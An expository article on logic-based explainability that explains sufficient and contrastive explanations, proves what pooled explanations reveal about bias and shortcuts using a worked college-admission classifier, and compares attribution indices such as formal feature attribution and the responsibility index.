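# Pooling formal explanations of single decisions to detect shortcuts across a dataset

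## What are a sufficient reason and a shortcut?

A formal explanation of a machine-learning decision is a small set of facts about the input and a proof that those facts guarantee the decision. The proof comes from an automated reasoner, a program that searches a mathematical description of the model for a counterexample and either finds one or proves that none exists. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the field to two teams that began independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche compiled Bayesian network classifiers into logical circuits. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva translated neural networks into constraints that a general-purpose solver can handle, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018).

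Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, but a model can score well there for a reason unrelated to the task. Much of the interest in explanations comes from this weakness in testing. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, recount a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient when they take the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it provided some information about how common the disease was where the image was taken.

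A test score does not show whether a model used a shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, without the images. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses the term "reasoning inflation" for the mistake of treating accuracy as direct evidence of reasoning from the image, when some of the correct answers could have been reached another way. Models may well use the image too, but a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish answers that relied on it from answers that did not.

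Explaining one decision helps an auditor understand only that decision. If an explanation of one X-ray singles out the token, the model may still rely on the lungs in the next thousand. Likewise, an explanation that shows no shortcut for one patient doesn't rule out shortcuts for the rest. Auditors can therefore pool explanations, which means combining the explanations of many inputs into one summary of the model. What that summary can establish depends on what each explanation guarantees, so the exact definitions matter.

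### The definitions

A classifier works on features numbered 1 to m. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The feature space 𝔽 is the set of all combinations of those values, including combinations that never occur in any data. The classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of 𝔽. An instance is one input, a list of values v = (v₁, …, vₘ), and the decision on it is c = κ(v). The notation follows *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026).

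Take a set X of features and hold them at the values they have in v. The set is enough for the decision if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c)$$

that is, if every point of the feature space that agrees with v on X gets the class c, whatever its other values are. A sufficient reason is a set X with this property from which nobody can remove a feature without losing the property. Many papers call the same thing an abductive explanation (AXp) or a prime-implicant explanation (PI-explanation), the latter after a much older notion in Boolean logic.

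The removal condition can shorten explanations even for models that people regard as readable. Marques-Silva follows one tic-tac-toe board down a branch of a decision tree. The branch tests five squares, so a reader who took it as the explanation would cite all five. But the x's in two of those squares, the top-right and bottom-right corners, are enough to force the prediction.

A contrastive explanation (CXp) turns the question round. It is a minimal set Y of features that can be changed, with all others held fixed, so that the decision changes:

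$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c)$$

The quantifier is now "some point" instead of "every point", so a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new values for Y will change the decision, though others may not. Marques-Silva describes sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "Why not?".

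The term "necessary reason" has different meanings in different papers. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues lists it as another name for a contrastive explanation, while *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses it to mean a decision's only sufficient reason.

### An admission classifier, worked by hand

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate their theory with a classifier for college admission. It admits an applicant exactly when

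**G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)**

holds, where G means good grades, E that the applicant passed the entrance exam, M that the applicant is male, and R that the applicant comes from a rich hometown. In words: good grades are compulsory, and any one of the other three completes the case. M and R are protected features, meaning features on which the decision should not depend. With four yes-or-no features the feature space has only sixteen points, so every claim about this classifier is easy to check on paper.

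The classifier admits Lisa, who has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. An algorithm can find a sufficient reason for this decision by starting with all four of her values fixed and going through the features one at a time. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether the decision could change. If so, it fixes the feature at Lisa's value again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature free for the rest of the search.

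| Feature dropped | Values still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | E=1, M=0, R=1 | Yes, with G=0 | Restore G |
| E | G=1, M=0, R=1 | No | Leave E out |
| M | G=1, R=1 | No | Leave M out |
| R | G=1 | Yes, with E=M=R=0 | Restore R |

This leaves {G, R}, so good grades and a rich hometown guarantee admission, whatever the applicant's exam result or sex. Which set remains depends on the order in which the procedure tries to drop facts. If it tries R before E, it can drop R because the exam result is still in place, but it must then keep E, which leaves {G, E}. These are Lisa's only two sufficient reasons.

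Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits him too. Dropping G would allow a rejection, so G must be kept. E can be dropped, since he failed the exam anyway and M and R are both still fixed. M can be dropped next because R is still fixed, but then R must be kept. The result is again {G, R}. Dropping R before M gives {G, M} instead. Both of Bob's reasons contain a protected feature, while Lisa has one that does not. Darwiche and Hirth prove theorems about what this difference implies about bias, in the single decision and in the classifier as a whole.

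One pass is enough, even though the definition covers all subsets, because fixing more values never makes a sufficient set insufficient. If the decision can change without G while three other values are fixed, it can also change without G when fewer are fixed, so a restored feature never needs a second test. For the same reason, if removing any single feature from the final set makes it insufficient, no smaller subset of it is sufficient either. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva gave this procedure for machine-learning models in 2018. It makes one solver call per feature, and the difficulty of those calls limits the method on large models.

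The procedure finds a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, but it may not find the shortest one. For example, a rejected applicant might have bad grades and no exam pass, and be neither male nor from a rich hometown. One sufficient reason for the rejection is {G}, because every applicant with bad grades is rejected. Another is {E, M, R}, because every applicant who fails all three of those conditions is also rejected. Both are minimal, because neither remains sufficient if a feature is removed.

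### Reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other

Lisa has two contrastive explanations, {G} and {E, R}. Changing her grades alone gets her rejected. Changing her exam result alone does not, because she still qualifies through her hometown, but changing both her exam result and hometown does. The table also includes Bob and Nancy, a third applicant from Darwiche and Hirth, whose good grades are the only thing in her favor.

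| Applicant | G, E, M, R | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 1, 1, 0, 1 | admit | {G, E}, {G, R} | {G}, {E, R} |
| Bob | 1, 0, 1, 1 | admit | {G, M}, {G, R} | {G}, {M, R} |
| Nancy | 1, 0, 0, 0 | reject | {E, M, R} | {E}, {M}, {R} |

The last two columns contain the same information in two forms. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) defines a minimal hitting set of a collection of sets as a minimal set that shares an element with each of them. The sufficient reasons of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. For instance, Lisa's contrastive explanations are {G} and {E, R}. A minimal set that hits both must contain G and either E or R, so her sufficient reasons are {G, E} and {G, R}.

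A set X of fixed features is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If X includes no feature from some contrastive explanation Y, all of Y is free to vary, so the decision can change and X is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose X includes a feature from every contrastive explanation. Any point with a different class differs from the instance on a set of features that contains a contrastive explanation, so it differs on some feature in X. Every point that agrees with the instance on X therefore has the same class, and X is sufficient. Marques-Silva traces the result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, where the same relation holds between sets of components that cannot all be working and sets of components whose failure would account for the fault.

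A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason for a decision if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation for it, so an auditor can look for a suspect feature in either kind of explanation. M appears in neither kind for Lisa, and logicians call such a feature irrelevant to the decision.

### How this differs from LIME, SHAP and heatmaps

The explanations most practitioners see carry no such guarantee. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's behaviour around one case, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that some measure rates as influential, without proof that those parts determine the outcome. SHAP divides a prediction among features by approximating Shapley values, which were developed in game theory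 to divide a payoff among players. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is in no sufficient reason above one that is in a sufficient reason, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the top-ranked feature is in no sufficient reason.

Lisa's case is a mild example. If all sixteen combinations are equally likely, M has a small Shapley value of −5/192 for her, although M appears in none of her reasons. This is reasonable, because being male would raise an average applicant's chances. Shapley values measure an average effect, while sufficient reasons record what is guaranteed, so some disagreement is expected. *Extending XReason* (2025) measured this disagreement for a model of network intrusions and reported average rank correlations with formal explanations of only 0.14 for SHAP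 and 0.18 for LIME. The comparison is rough, since a formal explanation only separates the features it includes from those it leaves out, so most features are tied.

### Shortcuts

A sufficient reason depends only on the function a model computes, while a shortcut also depends on the data and the model's intended purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The standard example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can label most of the pictures correctly from the background, but it then mislabels a landbird in front of a lake.

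The correlation is a property of the data. It may exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water, or come from the collection process, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to bear a photographer's signature. Researchers can measure it without inspecting the model suspected of using it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* describes one way, which is to train a model that sees only the text of a benchmark's questions and measure how much it improves. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of visual-spatial reasoning, that training improved the text-only model by 17.9 points. Such a result shows that the data contains a cue a model could use, but not that any other model uses it, a gap that *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) also stresses.

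Sufficient reasons can help show whether a model relies on a feature, which is a property of the model. Suppose a college's past decisions favoured applicants from rich hometowns. R then predicts the label in the records, whatever model is trained on them. A classifier that computes G ∧ E ignores R, so R appears in no sufficient reason for any of its decisions. The classifier G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) depends on R, and the sufficient reason {G, R} proves this without any records.

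Whether reliance on a shortcut does harm depends on what happens after deployment. Bell and Wang describe another stock example, in which a classifier that has learned to tell cows from camels by grass and sand fails on a photograph of a cow in the desert. But some non-causal correlations never break. Bell and Wang point out that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could go on predicting one from the other quite well. A stable correlation can still do harm. If the college keeps favouring rich hometowns, R will keep predicting its decisions, and Nancy will keep losing her place to people who differ from her only in where they grew up.

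The formula alone is not enough to determine whether a feature is legitimate. Swapping any two of E, M and R in G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) leaves the function unchanged, so a procedure that had only the formula would have to give passing the exam and being male the same verdict. Distinguishing them requires a judgement about admissions, which someone has to supply as a list of protected features or some other specification of the task. Likewise, in the bird example, the water would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one if the task were to classify habitats.

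That judgement is often vaguer than the word "spurious" suggests. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. In the others, a correlation counted as spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was not relevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not one a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these grounds. The grounds can conflict, and each leaves a choice open. No correlation generalises to every possible dataset, so someone must choose which datasets count. Relevance depends on the choice of label. For example, one picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows a person posing with a caught fish, and the person is irrelevant only because the picture is labelled "tench", the type of fish.

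The two literatures also use "relevant" differently. R is relevant to Lisa's admission in the logician's sense, since it appears in one of her sufficient reasons, but irrelevant to the task in the shortcut literature's sense. R is a suspect because both are true. A feature's relevance to the task can change while its logical relevance to a decision stays the same. Darwiche and Hirth note that a protected feature may have been unprotected when the classifier was designed. If so, every sufficient reason computed earlier remains correct, but some become evidence of a fault.

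## What can the reasons for single decisions prove about a whole classifier?

A protected feature in a sufficient reason may be evidence of bias in the decision, the classifier, or both. Darwiche and Hirth define the two kinds of bias separately and give a theorem for each. A decision is biased if changing only the applicant's protected features could change it, whether those features helped or hurt the applicant. A classifier is biased if it makes even one biased decision anywhere in the feature space.

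### Bias in one decision

A decision is biased if and only if every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

If at least one reason for a decision contains no protected feature, the decision is not biased. Changing the applicant's protected features leaves that reason in place, and the reason guarantees the decision.

Now suppose that every reason contains a protected feature. If the applicant's unprotected features alone guaranteed the decision, we could drop superfluous ones one at a time until we reached a reason with no protected feature, which contradicts the supposition. So some change to the protected features alone must alter the decision, which makes it biased by definition.

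Lisa's reasons are {G, E} and {G, R}. The first contains neither sex nor hometown, so her admission is unbiased. Bob's reasons are {G, M} and {G, R}. Each contains a protected feature, so his admission is biased. The classifier would still admit him if he were a woman or if he came from a poor town, but not if both were true. An auditor who varies one protected feature at a time would therefore miss the bias. Under the theorem, a decision is biased if every reason contains a protected feature, even if the reasons don't share the same one.

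The same test works on contrastive explanations. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, prove that a decision is biased exactly when one of its contrastive explanations consists entirely of protected features. Bob's decision has such an explanation, {M, R}. Lisa's has {E, R}, which doesn't qualify because the exam result (E) would also have to change.

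### From one decision to the classifier

A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

One direction follows from the previous theorem. A biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and each sufficient reason for a biased decision contains a protected feature.

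The other direction is the useful one, because it lets us use an applicant in the records to draw conclusions about applicants who may not be in them. Let the decision on v be c, let X be a sufficient reason for that decision, and let P be the protected features in X.

1. X is minimal, so X without P does not guarantee c. Some point w agrees with v on the rest of X and gets a different class.
2. Change w's values on P to those of v, and call the result w′. It agrees with v on all of X, so its class is c.
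3. The points w and w′ differ only in protected features, yet they get different classes. The decisions on both are biased.

This argument applies to Lisa's reason {G, R}, with P = {R}. The point w must be a rejected applicant with good grades, and only Nancy fits. If Nancy's hometown were rich, she would match the applicant Darwiche and Hirth call Heather, whom the classifier admits. Lisa would be admitted whatever her sex or hometown, but her admission still proves that the classifier treats Nancy and Heather differently because of their hometowns.

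The pair takes no extra work to produce, because the deletion procedure finds Nancy before it restores R to Lisa's reason. An auditor can run both applicants through the classifier and check the result without relying on the reasoner.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call a feature necessary to a decision if all of the decision's sufficient reasons contain it. They prove a closely related result, that every feature is either necessary to some decision or absent from every reason for every decision. The hometown is one of two routes to admission for Lisa, so it must be the only route for some other applicant, such as Heather.

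### Any suspect feature

Neither proof uses the fact that a feature is protected, so both theorems also hold for any suspect feature, such as a hospital's metal token, a photographer's signature or a word in a review. Darwiche and Hirth state the theorems for yes-or-no features, but the steps above depend only on whether two points agree on a feature, so they work for features with any number of values. For a single suspect feature, the second theorem means that the classifier's output depends on the feature if and only if the feature appears in a sufficient reason for some decision.

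It is easy to flip the suspect feature in each record and see whether the decision changes, but computing reasons can reveal the feature's influence in more decisions. In the admission example, flipping R changes the decision for two of the sixteen possible applicants, Heather and Nancy. R appears in a sufficient reason for six: the four with good grades and a rich hometown, and the two who have none of E, M and R. The ratio is particular to this classifier, but for any classifier, reasons reveal every case that flipping does. If flipping R changes a decision, every reason for that decision contains R, so computing one reason is enough.

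A stronger objection to pooling is that a solver can test whether the classifier depends on R at all without a dataset or reasons, by searching directly for two points that differ only in R and get different classes. Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks and decision trees, under standard assumptions, showing that a feature is in no reason for any decision is computationally easier than showing that it is in no reason for one given decision. Pooling therefore has to be justified by what reasons show beyond dependence, such as which other features accompany R and which inputs are affected.

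### The reasons for every possible input

A sufficient reason starts from an instance, but the guarantee it gives does not mention that instance again. Marques-Silva defines a global explanation of a class as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class, with no particular input in view. In logic these are the prime implicants of the class. The admission classifier has five:

| Class | Global explanations |
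|---|---|
| Admit | {G=1, E=1}, {G=1, M=1}, {G=1, R=1} |
| Reject | {G=0}, {E=0, M=0, R=0} |

The same survey defines a counterexample to a class as a minimal set of values that guarantees some other class. With only two classes, the counterexamples to admission are the global explanations of rejection. Each one contradicts every global explanation of admission on at least one feature, because otherwise some applicant could satisfy both and would have to be both admitted and rejected. For instance, {G=1, M=1} and {E=0, M=0, R=0} give M different values.

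Pooling all the sufficient reasons for every point in the feature space gives exactly the global explanations. A sufficient reason, written with its feature values, guarantees the class and would no longer do so if any feature were removed, so it is a global explanation. Conversely, assigning any values to the features that a global explanation leaves out gives a point in the feature space, and the explanation is a sufficient reason for the decision on that point. A dataset yields only the global explanations that at least one of its instances satisfies.

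It is easy to miss an explanation when listing them by hand. Marques-Silva uses a small rule list that decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth, beak and length. For the class "not a dolphin", his table gives two counterexamples, {no gills, many teeth} and {no gills, length 3}. It omits a third, {no gills, length 5}, which is the sufficient reason for the animal he explains elsewhere in the survey. With the list completed, the beak appears in no explanation of either class, so it never affects the classifier's decision.

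Bassan and colleagues, and more recently *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), use "global sufficient reason" for a different notion, namely a set of features without values that is sufficient for every input. The minimal such set is unique and consists of all the features that appear in any reason for any decision. For the admission classifier, it is {G, E, M, R}. This set shows that hometown affects some decisions, while the global explanation {G=1, R=1} also shows how.

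### What a dataset can miss

Suppose the college's records contain five applicants, all of whom passed the exam.

| G, E, M, R | Decision | All sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | admit | {G, E} |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | reject | {G} |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | reject | {G} |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | reject | {G} |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | reject | {G} |

The list of reasons is complete, the records include men and people from rich hometowns, and no reason contains M or R. More applicants of the same types would add no new reasons. The classifier G ∧ E, which ignores sex and hometown, makes the same five decisions for the same reasons, so we cannot use these explanations to distinguish it from the biased classifier.

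A single reason containing R proves that the classifier depends on R, but any number of reasons without R can't rule out that dependence unless they cover every case. The theorems don't establish how large a random sample must be to make missing a dependence on R unlikely, which is a statistical question.

A reason without R does, however, prove that changing R cannot alter the decision at any point the reason covers. {G=0} covers eight of the sixteen points and {G=1, E=1} covers four, and at none of those twelve can a change of sex or hometown alter the decision. All of the bias is therefore in the remaining four points, the applicants with good grades who failed the exam. If the reasons had covered all sixteen points without mentioning the protected features M and R, they would have proved the classifier unbiased.

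A single reason can cover far more inputs than the dataset contains. In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) describes a neural network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels, with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, three white pixels form a sufficient reason, meaning that the network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. This reason covers an eighth of the feature space, or 2²⁵³ images. Most of them don't resemble any digit, and some presumably look like a 1. Proving that a suspect pixel never matters would still require reasons that cover the remaining seven eighths.

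### Incomplete lists of reasons

The example above lists every reason for each of the five applicants' decisions. In practice, auditors often compute only one reason per instance. Even a dataset that contains Lisa can then fail to expose R, because the order in which the software deletes features may leave {G, E}, which omits R. In a larger admission example from Darwiche, an applicant named Robin has five sufficient reasons, three that include the rich hometown and two that don't. If the software returns only one of them, Robin's case reveals that the classifier uses hometown only if that reason includes it.

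A search that tries to drop the suspect feature last is more likely to find a reason that includes it, because fewer alternatives remain by then, but it can still miss one. For example, if R is the suspect feature and a decision's only reasons are {A, B} and {C, R}, a search that drops C first will end at {A, B}, even if it tries to drop R last.

If a single reason for a decision contains a suspect feature, the classifier depends on that feature. If it contains none, the decision does not depend on any suspect feature. A single reason can't prove that a decision is biased, because that requires all of the decision's reasons. Lisa's {G, R}, seen alone, could be mistaken for evidence that her own admission was biased, which it was not.

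Some software takes its reasons from a prime-implicant cover, a set of prime implicants that is enough to reproduce the classifier but may omit redundant ones. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of the function (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z). Its prime implicants are X ∧ Z, Y ∧ ¬Z and X ∧ Y, of which a cover can omit the last. When all three features are 1, the sufficient reasons are {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but that cover supplies only {X, Z}. An auditor who suspects Y therefore misses it on this instance, and one who suspects Z wrongly concludes that the decision is biased, because every listed reason contains Z. A cover of the whole class must include Y somewhere, because a formula without Y cannot reproduce a function that depends on it. However, an auditor can still miss Y by looking only at the parts of the cover that match a sample.

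Listing every reason is the obvious remedy, but Bassan and colleagues show that with n yes-or-no features one decision can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n of them. Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by working with the complete reason, which joins all of a decision's sufficient reasons with "or". For Lisa it is

$$(G \wedge E) \vee (G \wedge R) \;=\; G \wedge (E \vee R)$$

The complete reason for a decision preserves all the information in the list of sufficient reasons, because its prime implicants are exactly those sufficient reasons. It can be much shorter than the list, and if the classifier is already a suitable logical circuit, computing it takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

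Both theorems reduce to simple operations on this formula. Testing a decision for bias means replacing every unprotected condition with "true". Lisa's formula becomes true ∧ (true ∨ R), which always holds, so her admission is unbiased. Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), becomes M ∨ R, which can be false, so his admission is biased. Looking for bias in the classifier means setting R to true and then to false in Lisa's formula, which gives G and G ∧ E. These differ, so the classifier is biased.

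### How often, how much, and for whom

A classifier counts as biased whether half its decisions depend on hometown or only one does, but logic can at least describe the affected group. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, give a formula for all of a classifier's biased decisions. The biased admissions are the applicants whom the classifier admits but would reject under some other setting of the protected features, and the biased rejections are those it rejects but would admit under some other setting. Here the two groups together are the applicants satisfying G ∧ ¬E, which is four of the sixteen. In their five-feature example, Darwiche and Marquis use the formula to show that anyone who failed the exam and got in only because of a rich hometown must have had good grades and work experience.

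To turn such a group into a frequency, we need a probability for each kind of applicant. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) measure a set of features K by the probability that a random input gets the same class as a second one drawn at random from those that agree with it on K. If K = {G, E}, two applicants who agree on K can get different decisions only if they have good grades and failed the exam. When all sixteen combinations of features are equally likely, a quarter of pairs fit that description, and their decisions differ with probability 3/8. Two applicants with the same grades and exam result therefore get the same decision with probability 1 − 3/32, or about 91%. If only 2% of applicants fail the exam, the figure rises to 99.6%, although the classifier and the theorems' conclusions about it are unchanged.

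Those probabilities can be estimated from a dataset, but Koriche and Bounia warn that when there are many features, a dataset covers only a negligible part of the input space. An explanation fitted to it can miss feature interactions that appear only in the rest of that space.

Sufficient reasons also don't show how large a feature's effect is. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a feature that moves the score from 0.49 to 0.51 can appear in a reason, and so can one that moves it from 0.01 to 0.99. A feature that shifts every score but never moves one across the threshold appears in no reason.

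Finally, the inputs that prove dependence may never occur. If the college considers only people who have passed the exam, it will never consider Nancy or Heather, and the classifier's preference for rich hometowns will never decide a case. Liu and Lorini allow for this by defining classifiers on a restricted set of inputs, which can leave out impossible cases such as pregnant men. However, this restriction also changes which sets of features are sufficient. The problem is worse with images. The two images that prove a network's dependence on a corner pixel may both be static that no camera would record, and a large network may well depend on nearly every pixel in this sense. An auditor should look at the pair of inputs behind a hit before reporting it.

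## How are many explanations combined into one summary?

One decision can have several sufficient reasons, and a dataset contains many decisions, so an auditor has to combine the reasons for each decision, then combine the results across decisions. Each step can be done in several ways, and the choice affects the summary. For the ten college applicants described below, the role of one protected feature ranges from 20% to 50% across reasonable choices of method.

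### Combining the reasons for one decision

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) starts with a loan rule that approves anyone over 20 who wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700 and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all of these conditions has three sufficient reasons: {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. If the lender gives her only {Age, Purpose}, she cannot tell whether her credit score played any part. She could tell from a full list, but for a larger model that list may be too long to read.

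A score for each feature is a compromise. The simplest is the share of a decision's reasons that contain the feature, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, call formal feature attribution. If 𝔸 is the set of all sufficient reasons for a decision, the attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

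Lisa's reasons are {G, E} and {G, R}, so G gets an attribution of 1, E and R get 1/2 each, and M gets 0. A feature has an attribution above zero exactly when it is in at least one reason.

Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000. Its prediction for one separated salesman with a bachelor's degree has two reasons, {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}. Education is in both reasons, so it scores 1, while working hours and marital status are each in one and score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave some weight to his family relationship, which is in neither reason, and both failed to rank education highest.

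This score ignores the length of the reasons. A feature that is one of two in a reason arguably contributes more than one of ten, so Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which each reason divides one unit of credit equally among its features:

$$\mathrm{wffa}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{X \in \mathbb{A},\, i \in X} \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The weighted scores for a decision always add up to 1. The unweighted ones add up to the average size of a reason, which is 2 for Lisa.

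Both formulas come from the study of voting. In this analogy, features are voters, and a sufficient set is a coalition large enough to win. A sufficient reason is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. The Holler-Packel index measures a voter's power by the number of such coalitions the voter belongs to. The Deegan-Packel index also weights each coalition by one over its size. Biradar and colleagues point out that dividing these indices by the number of reasons gives the two attributions of Yu and colleagues.

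Biradar and colleagues add the responsibility index, which they adapt from a measure of causal strength. It is one over the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature, or zero if there is none. The loan applicant's scores are:

| Feature | Formal feature attribution | Size-weighted attribution | Responsibility index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
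| Credit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Bank | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by listing a set of properties that only that index fully satisfies, as game theorists do for the Shapley value. All three indices give zero to a feature that appears in no reason (null feature), and renumbering the features does not change them (symmetry).

The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy minimal monotonicity. This property requires a feature to score at least as high in decision B as in decision A if every reason for A that contains the feature is also a reason for B. Among indices with these three properties, only the Holler-Packel index has scores that add up to the combined length of all the reasons, and only the Deegan-Packel index has scores that add up to the number of reasons.

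Besides null feature and symmetry, the responsibility index needs different axioms. A feature's score may not fall when the smallest reason containing it gets smaller, and a feature must score 1 if the only reason containing it has no other features. When features are merged, the new feature's score may not exceed the sum of its parts' scores, and it must equal that sum if the parts together form the smallest reason containing each of them.

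These theorems help little in choosing a score, because their conditions on the totals nearly restate the formulas. Someone who doesn't already have a view on what the scores should add up to won't get one from the axioms.

Dividing by the number of reasons causes a problem. Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy null feature, symmetry and minimal monotonicity and also always add up to 1 across features. Under the loan rule, an applicant who qualifies only through her credit score has one reason, {Credit}, so Credit must score 1. Likewise, Bank must score 1 for an applicant who qualifies only through his savings. An applicant with both has the reasons {Credit} and {Bank}. By minimal monotonicity each feature keeps its score of 1, so the total is 2.

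The size-weighted attribution does add up to 1, so it must break one of the other conditions, and it breaks minimal monotonicity. The attribution of an applicant's credit score drops from 1 to 1/2 when she also has savings, even though the score still guarantees approval by itself. This is harmless within one decision, but across a dataset it makes a suspect feature's average attribution depend partly on how many other explanations each person's outcome has.

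Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, give cases where they think the rankings go wrong. Suppose a decision's reasons are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Formal feature attribution ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1, even though feature 1 alone settles the outcome. The responsibility index can err the other way, by scoring a feature in one reason of size two above a feature in ten reasons of size three.

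The ranking can also depend on which kind of explanation one counts. Suppose a classifier requires x₁ and either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄, and all four are true in the instance being explained. The sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, so feature 1 ranks first with an attribution of 1, and the others each get 1/2. The contrastive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so counting these instead puts feature 2 first with 2/3, and feature 1 falls to 1/3. The two lists contain the same information, so the rankings differ only because of how the features are counted.

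Létoffé and colleagues show that two other voting measures, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, give the same scores either way. Both indices count every sufficient set, minimal or not, that would stop being sufficient without the feature being scored. There can be exponentially many such sets, so Létoffé and colleagues also propose a score based on coverage, which is the share of the feature space to which the reasons containing the feature apply.

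The responsibility index can reveal a shortcut that formal feature attribution obscures. Suppose a photographer's signature is enough to guarantee the label "waterbird", and the same picture has 999 other reasons for that label, all made of plumage. The signature's attribution is 0.1%, weighted or not, but its responsibility is 1. This picture would keep its label without the signature, yet anyone could force the same label on another picture by adding it. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls formal feature attribution an "unbiased" measure of influence. It does treat all reasons equally, but here that gives a very low score to the signature, which an auditor would most like to see.

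### Ten admitted applicants

Suppose the college admits ten applicants, all with good grades and none from a rich hometown.

| Applicants | G, E, M, R | Sufficient reasons | Attribution to M | Would changing M alone change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | {G, E} | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | {G, E}, {G, M} | 1/2 | No |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | {G, M} | 1 | Yes |

How much does being male matter to these admissions? Each of the following figures is a correct answer to some version of the question.

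| Figure | Value | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that depend on M | 2 of 10 (20%) | How many applicants got in only because they are male? |
| Mean attribution to M | 3.5 of 10 (35%) | If we pick an applicant at random, and then one of that applicant's reasons, how likely is it to contain M? |
| Pooled reasons that contain M | 5 of 13 (38%) | If we pick one reason at random from the whole list, how likely is it to contain M? |
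| Decisions with some reason that contains M | 5 of 10 (50%) | For how many applicants are good grades and being male enough? |
| One arbitrary reason per applicant | 20% to 50% | None, unless we know how the software chose the reasons |

The range in the last row comes from the three men who passed the exam. Software that tries to drop M before E returns {G, E} for all three, so M appears in two of the ten reasons. If it tries to drop E first, M appears in five.

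Choosing the order at random for each applicant gives 35% on average here, which matches the mean attribution only by coincidence. Random orders favour short reasons. If a decision's reasons are {1} and {2, 3}, the search ends at {2, 3} only when it tries to drop feature 1 first, which happens a third of the time. Averaging over random orders would therefore give feature 1 a score of 2/3, while its attribution is 1/2.

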